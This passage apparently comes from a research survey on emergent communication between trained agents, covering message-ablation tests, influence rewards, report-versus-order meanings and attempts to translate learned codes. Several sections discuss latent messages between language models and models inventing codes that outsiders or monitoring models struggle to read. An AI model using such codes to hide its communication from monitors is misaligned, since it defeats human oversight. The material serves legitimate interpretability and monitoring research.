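Lowe and colleagues recommend retraining a team without the channel rather than muting a trained team. But retraining compares two different teams and doesn't show which messages matter. Equal rewards for the two teams don't rule out communication, because the one without a channel may have learned a fixed convention that works just as well.

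Muting keeps the same team and replaces its messages with zeros. Lowe and colleagues warn that this can make a team fail even if the messages contained nothing useful, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In a deployed DIAL team, muting can instead understate how much the messages matter, because 0 is one of the team's two ordinary messages. In the switch example, muting changes only the 10% of messages that would have been 1.

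Replacing messages with random ones changes how often each message occurs, and can hide the receiver's dependence on messages if it exists only in some situations. In Patel and colleagues' navigation task, for example, random messages did no harm while the goal was in view.

Swapping gives the receiver a message that the sender produced in another episode. This keeps the messages real and equally common, and changes only how they match the situation. With a one-bit channel, though, many swapped messages are identical to the originals (82% in the switch example). The researcher can avoid this by swapping only between episodes with different messages. A swapped message can also contradict the receiver's own observation in a way that never happened in training.

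A researcher can instead force a particular message and predict the receiver's response, as Eccles and colleagues did when they steered an agent to one tunnel. This is a demanding test because the prediction can fail. The researcher should choose the message using one set of episodes and test it on another. A forced message may have no effect in situations where the sender would never send it.

The last test is to inspect the weights that connect the message to the receiver's first layer. If they are all zero, the message cannot affect the receiver, but nonzero weights prove very little. In the matrix games, Lowe and colleagues found that the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, even though changing the message hardly ever changed the action.

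### Replacing hidden messages between language models

People can't read the internal numbers that some language models exchange, so replacement tests are especially useful there. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested systems in which one model passes on its cache, the numbers it has stored while reading a text. In one task, only the sender saw four pairs of made-up words. The receiver got one word and had to choose its partner from four options. The results for one model, over three runs of 500 questions, were:

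| What the receiver got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The right cache | 100% |
| A cache with irrelevant word pairs | 24% |
| The cache from another question | 11% |
| A cache of zeros | 2% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and the cache from another question did worse because it misled the receiver. About 64% of the receiver's answers matched the correct option for the question the cache came from, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache held irrelevant pairs. The zeros gave only 2%, so they must have disrupted the model itself, because a receiver that merely lacked information could still guess.

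The same tests gave very different results on medical exam questions, which the receiver could often answer alone. Accuracy was 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with a cache from another question. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, and replacing it with random numbers left 0 correct answers out of 2,500. A researcher who had only muted the channel with zeros would have credited the messages with almost 15 points, but nearly all of that came from having a well-formed cache, whatever question it was about.

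Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the word-pair task to C2C, a system that translates one model's cache into a form another model can use. The receiver answered correctly 23% of the time whether it got the cache for the question it was answering or for a different one, and 6% of the time when it got zeros instead. C2C's messages clearly affected the receiver, but there was no sign that they conveyed the relevant facts.

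Even when a message's content is useful, a second agent may not be needed to produce it. In Zhang and Emu's school mathematics test, the receiver scored 5.17 points higher with the right message than with a mismatched one, but no higher than with a message it produced for itself using the same amount of computation. The 5.17-point estimate may be too high, since the test used 100 problems. Cheng and colleagues tested the same model and benchmark with 500 problems and five runs, though with different settings, and found a gain of 1.52 points.

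A researcher can test whether a receiver uses a particular fact by changing that fact in the sender's input and letting the sender write a new message. This avoids the artificial messages created by substituting zeros or random numbers. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, did this with models that write an answer by repeatedly revising a whole draft. The sender passed on four lists of 128 numbers, and the receiver's own input stayed the same. With a small model, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9%. With a larger model on a different task, the receiver followed the new fact every time. The researchers had trained the channel to carry such facts, so the results don't show that agents would invent such a code themselves.

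They also split the two facts needed for a science question between two models. The receiver chose among eight answers.

| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| From the same question | 80.8% |
| From a question with a different answer | 46.8% |

The receiver's accuracy was 25.8 points lower with the last message than with no message on the same questions. So on at least 25.8% of them, it answered correctly from its own information but incorrectly after receiving the message.

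### Effects that take several steps

One-step CIC misses the effect of any message that the receiver stores for later, such as the early bits in multi-step MNIST. To measure a later effect, a researcher can save the whole game when the message arrives, including every agent's memory, and run it twice from that point, once with the original message and once with a different one. The researcher then compares the actions and rewards over a fixed number of steps.

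Checking every possibility soon takes too much computation, since five symbols from a vocabulary of ten can form 100,000 different messages. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender's own policy and following only the agents near the sender for a limited time, but they did not test this. The method would also need changing for a deployed DIAL team, because a sender that puts all its probability on one message would produce the same sample every time. Using messages from other episodes would add some variety.

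The researcher must also decide whether later messages can change in response to the altered one. Suppose an altered message sends a robot the wrong way. If the sender is free to notice and correct the mistake, the final outcome may hardly change. If the researcher freezes the later messages, the robot may never arrive. Letting the sender react measures the message's effect in normal use, while freezing the later messages measures its effect without a correction. Repetition can also hide an effect. If a sender repeats a warning three times, changing one copy may make no difference even though changing all three would.

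Random events can make two continuations differ even when the message is the same. Using the same random numbers in both reduces this difference, and repeating the original message several times shows how much remains. Zhang and Emu also test the software by checking that replacing a message with itself has no effect, and that hiding the message from the receiver removes any difference between the effects of different messages.

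A message can also work entirely through the reply it produces. In one of Gazzaev and colleagues' tasks, one model knew which of ten codes it needed and the other had the list of codes. The first model was right every time when it could send a request and then receive a reply, but only 10.8% of the time with a single exchange just before the answer, about the same as with no message. The request was useful only because it changed the reply, so a test that held the reply fixed would have shown no effect of the request on the final answer.

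### Does rewarding influence spoil the measure?

Jaques and colleagues used causal influence to train agents as well as to study them. Each sender's messages earned the reward

r = αe + βc

where e is the ordinary reward from the game, c is the influence of the sender's last message, and α and β are weights. The influence is

c = Σ KL( p(a′ | m, s′) ‖ p(a′ | s′) )

where the sum runs over the other agents, a′ is another agent's next action and s′ is what that agent sees. The second distribution is the agent's average behaviour over the messages the sender might have sent. Averaged over those messages, each term is the mutual information between message and action in that situation, which is what CIC measures.

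The tests used two games in which five agents collect apples, each for its own reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The influence reward raised the group's total reward in both games for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the messages were learned from influence alone.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful, because receivers learn their actions only from the game's reward and can ignore any message that doesn't help. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points, agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But agents that learned well in general might both earn more and respond more to messages, so the correlation doesn't establish that the messages raised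 their rewards. They also note that their agents met repeatedly, so an unreliable sender would lose its influence over time. That might not hold for agents that meet only once.

A message can also influence the receiver without helping or harming it. Suppose two apple trees are equally good, and a receiver goes to the left tree after a 1 and to the right tree after a 0. The message has the maximum influence on a choice between two actions, but the receiver would collect just as many apples without it. The game's reward doesn't train the receiver to ignore the message, and the influence reward encourages the sender to keep sending it.

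A high CIC in agents trained this way still shows that the receiver responds, because the test changes the message directly. It is much weaker evidence that communication arose because it helped, since training rewarded the influence. Lowe and colleagues recommend using several measures because agents may learn to exploit any one of them.

Some of the other measures Jaques and colleagues report are not very independent. Their agents showed high instantaneous coordination only when influence was at or above its average, which was less than 10% of the time. Selecting moments when the message strongly affected the action makes a relationship between the two very likely. The group's total reward is a better check, but it can also mislead. In Harvest, the total was very high when one agent failed to learn, because fewer agents were picking the apples. The researchers excluded those runs.

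### Influence without benefit

A teammate's messages can make a receiver perform worse, even when nobody has tampered with them. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, studied pairs of language models in which a sender with more background information wrote a short text message to a receiver. The receiver then chose a target, such as a file or a tool, and what to do with it. The table shows how often one receiver got both right.

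| Task | No message | Message from a larger model | Message from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding and repairing code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools in a conversation) | 88.9% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (choosing a function to call) | 98.0% | 75.0% | 91.0% |

The larger model's messages helped when the receiver lacked information about the code and hurt when the receiver could already do well alone. On at least 17 of the 72 ToolSandbox steps and at least 23 of the 100 BFCL steps, the receiver chose correctly without a message and wrongly with one. The harm also depended on which models were paired. With a different sender, all six OpenAI models tested as receivers did better on ToolSandbox with messages than without.

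These scores don't show whether the messages contained bad advice or the receiver misused good advice. To separate the two, Xie and colleagues gave the same stored ContextBench messages to eight receivers. DeepSeek-R1 found the right target 73% of the time and almost always chose the right action for it. GLM-5 found the right target 74% of the time but got both the target and the action right only 38% of the time. In a similar test with another sender, some receivers chose to read a file when they should have edited it.

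More communication doesn't always help either. On Gazzaev and colleagues' science questions, four rounds of messages gave 80.8% accuracy, while a single exchange just before the answer gave 87.8%. Zhang and Emu found that a message's immediate influence poorly predicted its value. On competition mathematics problems, messages raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, including in runs where they barely changed the probabilities for the first word of the answer. On easier benchmarks, messages sometimes changed those probabilities a lot without improving accuracy.

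CIC cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how much a message changes the receiver's action, not whether the change helps. A message that raises a robot's chance of braking from 10% to 90% gets the same score whether a car is coming or the road is clear. A researcher can tell the cases apart with the same saved situations by recording the reward after each message as well as the action.

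## If a message works, what does it mean?

People who call a learned message meaningful may mean that it carries information about the world, that it changes what the receiver does, or that it has a stable content someone could put into words. Tabulating messages against observations tests whether they carry information, and changing a message while holding everything else fixed tests whether it affects the receiver's behaviour. A message can pass both tests even if nobody can put its content into words.

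According to *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), an outside observer can describe a signal by what the sender probably saw, given the signal, or by what the receiver will probably do. Even if the observer is certain of both, "the left door is open" and "go left" may be equally good translations.

### Reports and orders

The philosopher David Lewis studied this ambiguity in *Convention* (1969). In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver then chooses an action. The smallest version has two states, two signals and two actions. Both players earn 1 if the action fits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

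Suppose exactly one of two doors is open. The sender can see which, and a robot has to leave the room.

| Open door | Message | Robot goes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | left | 500 |
| right | 0 | right | 500 |

The message has 1 bit of mutual information with the open door and 1 bit with the robot's action. Both values would be the same whether the message was a report of which door is open or an order to go left or right, and more episodes would not change that. Forcing a message doesn't distinguish the two either. If a researcher sends 1, the usual message for the left door, while the right door is open, the robot goes left whether it is acting on a false report or following a bad order.

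The ambiguity comes from the game, because in Lewis games the state of the world is synonymous with the correct action, according to *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021). Huttegger concludes in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) that a signal in such a game refers to a state and an action together. Franke similarly describes the meanings that evolve as hybrids of assertions and directives in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012).

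Lewis separated reports from orders by asking who has to deliberate. A signal is a report if the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver must work out what to do, and an order if the sender works out what to do and the receiver complies. Huttegger applies this to animal calls. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm for a snake, they stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so the call resembles a report. The leopard alarm usually sends them straight up a tree, so it is more like an order.

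Huttegger suggests that the alarm calls of Californian ground squirrels distinguish urgent danger from danger that leaves time to think. The squirrels seem to have one call for hawks and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the "hawk" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a hawk that is still far away. An observer who had seen only nearby hawks and distant ground predators would have missed this evidence.

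Deliberation is hard to measure in neural networks, because two DIAL agents may have identical networks and do the same amount of computation at every step. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes an alternative by the philosopher Kevin Zollman that uses information instead. A message is a report if it fully determines the state but not the action, and an order if it fully determines the action but not the state. A researcher can calculate this from a log, but only if the same state sometimes calls for different actions.

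### Changing the receiver's goal

One way to arrange that is to vary the receiver's goal. Suppose the robot sometimes has to leave through the open door and sometimes repair the closed one. The sender sees the doors and knows the robot's task.

| Open door | Robot's task | Correct move | Message in a code of reports | Message in a code of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | leave | left | 1 | 1 |
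| left | repair | right | 1 | 0 |
| right | leave | right | 0 | 0 |
| right | repair | left | 0 | 1 |

Both codes let the robot succeed every time. If the four cases are equally common, the reports have 1 bit of mutual information with the open door and 0 bits with the robot's move. These two values are reversed for the orders.

Researchers can test the receiver separately by keeping the message fixed and changing only the receiver's task. If the message is 1, a robot that treats messages as reports goes left when its task is to leave and right when its task is to repair, while a robot that treats them as orders goes left for both tasks.

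If only the robot knows its task, orders are right only half the time, so training favours reports. But the task has to vary during training. A robot trained only to leave can't be expected to respond sensibly to a new task, so its failure would not show that the old messages were orders. For a pair trained on one goal, there may be no fact about whether the messages are orders or reports.

Some of DIAL's original tasks already contain this variation. In the three-prisoner riddle, the switch position for "two have visited" leads a newcomer to make the announcement and a returning visitor to do nothing, so it works as a report. When two agents guess each other's digits, however, "my digit is 6" always coincides with "answer 6", so the message could be either a report or an instruction.

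Chen built a game in which a message can be either an order or a report that the receiver must combine with what it knows. The state has three parts, A, B and C, each with two values. The sender sees A and B, and the receiver sees C. For one value of A, B alone determines the right action, while for the other the receiver has to combine B with C. The sender transmits two symbols, so one can stand for A and the other for B. Chen interprets the symbol for A as marking whether the message is an order or a report.

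Simulated agents sometimes learned this code, but there are 24 ways to assign four messages to the four combinations of A and B, and all of them can earn the full reward. Only eight give each symbol a fixed meaning. Agents that learned a perfect code ended up with one of these eight about a third of the time, as they would by choosing among the 24 at random. In the other codes, a symbol might stand for one value of B when A is 1 and the other value when A is 2. Each whole message still stands for one combination of A and B, but it can't be translated symbol by symbol.

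### Places or directions?

Reports and orders are also hard to separate in a navigation game that Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020) studied in *Learning to cooperate*. A sender sees a goal on a 5 × 5 grid and sends one message to a receiver, which starts in the centre and has to walk to the goal. To interpret the messages, the researchers moved the goal to every possible cell and recorded the message sent. They also gave the receiver each message and recorded its preferred move in every cell.

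Kajić and colleagues interpret the messages both as places, such as "upper left room", and as directions, such as "up". The receiver always starts in the centre, so the upper left room is always up and to the left. Starting the receiver elsewhere would help separate the two readings, because a message that names a room should still lead there. The recorded moves could be used for this, but the researchers traced the routes only from the centre.

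The meaning of a message can depend on how many messages are available, even when the task stays the same. In four of the five layouts, about eight messages were enough for the receiver to take the shortest path to every goal, because goals along the same path can share a message. With nine messages available, the sender mostly grouped goals by path, which suggests that the messages gave directions. As the number of messages grew, the sender tended to give each location its own message, which is closer to reporting a place.

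### Extracting rules from messages

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, tried to automate the search for content. Their algorithm needs a set of messages and a list of attributes for the pictures that the messages describe. It works as follows:

1. Group the messages by the value of one attribute, such as "both shapes are circles".
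2. Within each group, find the positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions are constant, record them as a combination.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in every group.

The researchers tested the algorithm on ten speakers and ten listeners that played a game of identifying pictures. One set of pictures showed two simple shapes in different positions relative to each other. For one version of the agents, seven of the ten symbols in every message never changed. The algorithm found rules linking the other three to the kinds of shape and whether they were filled in, but found none linking them to the shapes' relative position. That version averaged the image features, which can remove spatial detail, so its speakers may not have had any information about position to send.

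These rules make it easier to predict a message from a picture than a picture from a message. The first of the three changing symbols is 12 for two empty circles, but also for empty squares and crosses, so a reader who sees a 12 can't conclude that the picture contains circles.

The second set was photographs of people, animals and round objects. The structure score in this table is the correlation, as a percentage, between how much two pictures differ and how much their messages differ.

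| Pictures | Listener's accuracy | Structure score | Rules per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 24% to 36% | 13 to 24 | 6 to 10 |
| Photographs | 94% to 95% | 0.0 to 0.2 | 12 to 25 |

The code that worked much better had almost no structure that matched the listed attributes. For one speaker, each rule tied a whole combination of symbols to a single attribute value, such as skateboarding, so the rules were more like separate dictionary entries than a grammar.

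The algorithm can find only meanings that a researcher has listed. If the agents identified photographs by brightness, but brightness was not on the list, the rules would not include it. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that choosing attributes is harder for complex images. The rules also describe only what the speaker sends, so showing which parts the listener uses requires a separate test.

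### A claim of human-understandable language

In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) claims that agents learned an effective language that humans can understand. The agents use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The method is called a differentiable inter-agent transformer, but unlike DIAL, it passes no gradient from the listener to the speaker.

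The best evidence comes from a game with six shapes in two colours. This is the paper's combined vocabulary:

| | T | Square | Diagonal cross | Upright cross | Vertical line | Horizontal line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | eee, ee | d | e | be | b | bbb, bb |
| Blue | aaa, aa | f | a | ca | c | ccc, cc |

Replacing e with a, d with f, and b with c turns every red message into its blue counterpart. A person could learn this rule quickly. But the paper's separate lists for colour and shape include seven sequences that are missing here, such as "cabc" and "ffd". The sequence "ffd" mixes a letter used for blue with one used for red. The paper doesn't report how often each sequence occurred, so the exceptions could be rare or common.

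Bhardwaj also suggests that the vertical and horizontal lines share a letter because they look alike, but the rules of the game could explain this too. The speaker adds one letter per turn, and the listener guesses after each letter until it is right or runs out of time, so a second letter appears only after a wrong guess. The listener may try "vertical line" after b and "horizontal line" after bb, whatever the shapes look like. The T and the diagonal cross also share a letter, although they are not especially similar.

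The other trials support the claim less well. The agents learned a complete code for four possible observations using two letters, but with ten observations and three letters, they learned messages for all but one observation. In a much larger version, they found consistent messages for only a small share of the observations.

In a rescue game on a 3 × 3 grid, the messages distinguished just two areas. The rescuer found the survivor 65% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. When the researcher added an obstacle, the agents did not settle on a stable code, and the figures were 39% and 32%. The paper shows a small code that a reader can largely decipher, but not that the method generally produces one. It reports no test with human readers.

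### Can a person send the messages?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, included a person in the agents' communication channel. Four predators had to catch prey on a grid, which required at least two of them to be next to it. The predators could not see each other, but they exchanged four-bit messages.

The researchers made a map on which similar observations were close together and coloured each one by the message an agent had sent. A person could then find a new observation's place on the map and choose the most likely message. The person did this for one predator, while the trained network chose messages for the other three. The predators did slightly worse than when the network chose all the messages, but better than when one predator's messages were random.

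This shows that the code was regular enough for a person to use with a reference chart, but not that the person understood it. Someone can order dinner from a phrasebook without knowing what any of the words mean. A stronger test would hide the map and ask people to predict what an unfamiliar message will make a predator do. The comparison is also rough, because it averages 20 episodes for the person and 200 for each of the other conditions.

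### Meeting a stranger

Chauhan and Bera swapped partners between drone-and-vehicle teams and found that a code can be stable within a team but useless outside it. A simple way to check for this is to pair agents from separate training runs.

Cope and Schoots used a version of DIAL to train agents for such meetings in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), and updated their account in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (2024). In their game, a teacher and a student see the same three observations one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the observations again. It sends a final symbol, and the student has to name the observation.

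The teacher could use the opening to demonstrate a code. With ordinary training, the agents didn't need this demonstration, because they could store a fixed code in their weights. They were always right with the partner they had trained with but only 39% of the time with new partners, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Cope and Schoots tried two ways of disrupting fixed codes during training. Channel permutation randomly relabels all five symbols at the start of each episode and keeps those labels throughout, so the student has to learn them from the opening. Message mutation sometimes replaces a symbol with one that has not yet appeared in the episode, so the teacher must also keep track of what the student received.

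| Training | Correct with strangers |
|---|---|
| No randomisation | 39% |
| Permutation of all symbols | 96% |
| Mutation of 30% of messages | 98% |
| Mutation of every message | 49% |

When every message mutated, the channel produced a different symbol for each observation, so the teachers did not learn to do this themselves. The mutation experiments also used extra training terms that rewarded a consistent code, but without mutation those terms did not produce agents that could work with unfamiliar partners.

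A dictionary compiled from earlier games would do little to help an observer understand these students, because they learn what each symbol means from the current episode. An observer who watches the opening of the episode can learn the code the same way. However, the game has only three observations and includes time to demonstrate each one. A team of drones in an emergency may not have time for such demonstrations.

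The same experiments produced a code that is easy to misread. In some agents trained with the extra terms but no randomisation, the symbols stood for time steps. The teacher always sent symbol 4 first, whatever it saw, and chose its final symbol according to when the hidden observation had appeared. The opening symbols would look meaningless in a table of symbols against observations, but the pattern is clear when the symbols are tabulated against time steps. Changing one activation function in the network determined which kind of code emerged.

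### Understanding a language without speaking it

Agents can even fail to understand their own messages. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained agents to forage on a small grid. In one game, two agents each see the score of a different item, and they must pick up the higher-scoring item together. Each agent sends one of four symbols at each step, and the two learn separately from reward.

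| Training | Success with another agent | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, sometimes with themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents, never with themselves | 97.7% | 94.4% |

In the first pair, each agent had learned to send one code and understand another. Training each agent with a second partner or with itself largely solved the problem. A monitor therefore can't assume that all the agents in a team send the same code, and may need a separate dictionary for each sender.

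Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues call this property interchangeability, one of five features of human language they look for. They define their score as success with others divided by success with oneself, which gives about 15 for the first pair. But they treat a score near 1 as good and report low scores for pairs like this, so they probably divided the other way round, which gives 0.07.

The other four features are harder to establish from the measures they use:

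- Arbitrariness means that symbols get their meaning by agreement. The evidence is that two agents can use different codes and still work together.
- Compositionality means building messages from reusable parts. The researchers measure it with a structure score like the one for the picture games. Among agents that also trained with themselves, a population of two scored highest, but the researchers warn that such a code may be overfitted to one partner.
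- Displacement means referring to things that are out of sight or in the past. In a second game, agents could exchange messages only when they were next to each other. A simple classifier could recover from their messages where and when an item had appeared, with better accuracy than chance.
- Cultural transmission means passing a language on. In a ring of 15 agents that trained with their neighbours and themselves, codes became less similar and success fell as the distance between two agents grew.

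None of these measures provides a translation. A code can have several language-like properties while nobody knows what a particular message means.

The researchers also removed the channel and tested agents on episodes where both items had high scores. Agents that could see each other succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that could not and 85% for agents with messages. The agents that could see each other had apparently learned to get information from each other's movements, which a person monitoring only the messages would miss.

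### Words that models coin

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, start with human language but can depart from it. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues had one model describe one of ten pictures so that another could pick it out. The four models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

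When the researchers asked for ordinary descriptions, the models rarely invented words unless they were limited to a single word. Under that limit, GPT-4o used new words 14% to 64% of the time, depending on the pictures. Some, such as "Surfdog", are easy to understand, while others, such as "blorple", are not.

The researchers also told models to develop a code that was either brief or hard for an outsider to read. This table shows how often different models chose the right flag when GPT-4o used a hidden code. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

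| Receiver | Knows the code | Invents its own code for the same pictures | Doesn't know there is a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| Pixtral | 88% | 22% | 12% |

A second copy of GPT-4o could often work out the messages without seeing the code, which suggests that similar models tend to invent similar codes. Preventing two copies of a model from agreeing on a code in advance may therefore not stop them from sharing one, and a monitor from the same model family may read the messages better than one from another family.

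A low score in the study doesn't always show that a code was hard to read. When Pixtral both sent and received messages about photographs, a monitoring copy that didn't know about the code got 12% right. But Pixtral pairs got only 12% to 17% right with plain English descriptions of photographs, so the monitor might have failed even without a code.

Fifteen people also tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's messages, without seeing its codes.

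| Reader | Plain English, five words | Brief code, one word | Hidden code, five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |

People did about as well as the average model. GPT-4o did better than people even in plain English, so its lead on the codes is partly due to being better at the task. People found the brief code hard, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Some of that difficulty comes from the one-word limit, since GPT-4o pairs scored only 78% on flags when they used a single word of ordinary language.

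Sharing the code raised Pixtral's score from 12% to 88%, so requiring agents to record their vocabulary could help a monitor considerably. Carmeli and colleagues did not test whether the code would help people as much. The monitor would also have to check that the agents use the words as they define them.

### Is success enough?

An engineer could reasonably object that a protocol only needs to work. We don't usually expect an English translation of every number inside a neural network, and a learned message is much like one of those numbers. Making messages readable can also reduce performance. In Li and colleagues' version of the lever game, real-valued messages worked better than any of the discrete ones. Strings of 32 bits came closest, but they allow about four billion messages, far too many for a person to learn. How much performance drops depends on the task. When simulated robots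 had to carry a package together, choosing from 32 symbols worked about as well as sending real numbers.

A pair of agents can have a high success rate and still fail when one of them is replaced. The foraging pair succeeded 98.7% of the time, but replacing a broken agent with a copy of its partner would have cut the success rate to about 6.5%. Testing each agent with a copy of itself and with agents it didn't train with would reveal this weakness without anyone translating a message.

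The cause of a failure is harder to find without knowing what the message means. Suppose the robot receives a 1, goes left and hits a closed door. If 1 means "the left door is open", the message was false, and the engineer should check the sender's camera. If 1 means "the left door is closed", the message was true and the robot misused it. The team's success rate is the same in both cases.

The engineer can replay the episode with a different message to see whether that message would have prevented the crash, but only afterwards and only if they can recreate the situation. If the engineer knows what 1 means, a monitor can compare the message with a door sensor and stop the robot before it moves. The engineer only needs to translate the messages that could lead to serious harm.
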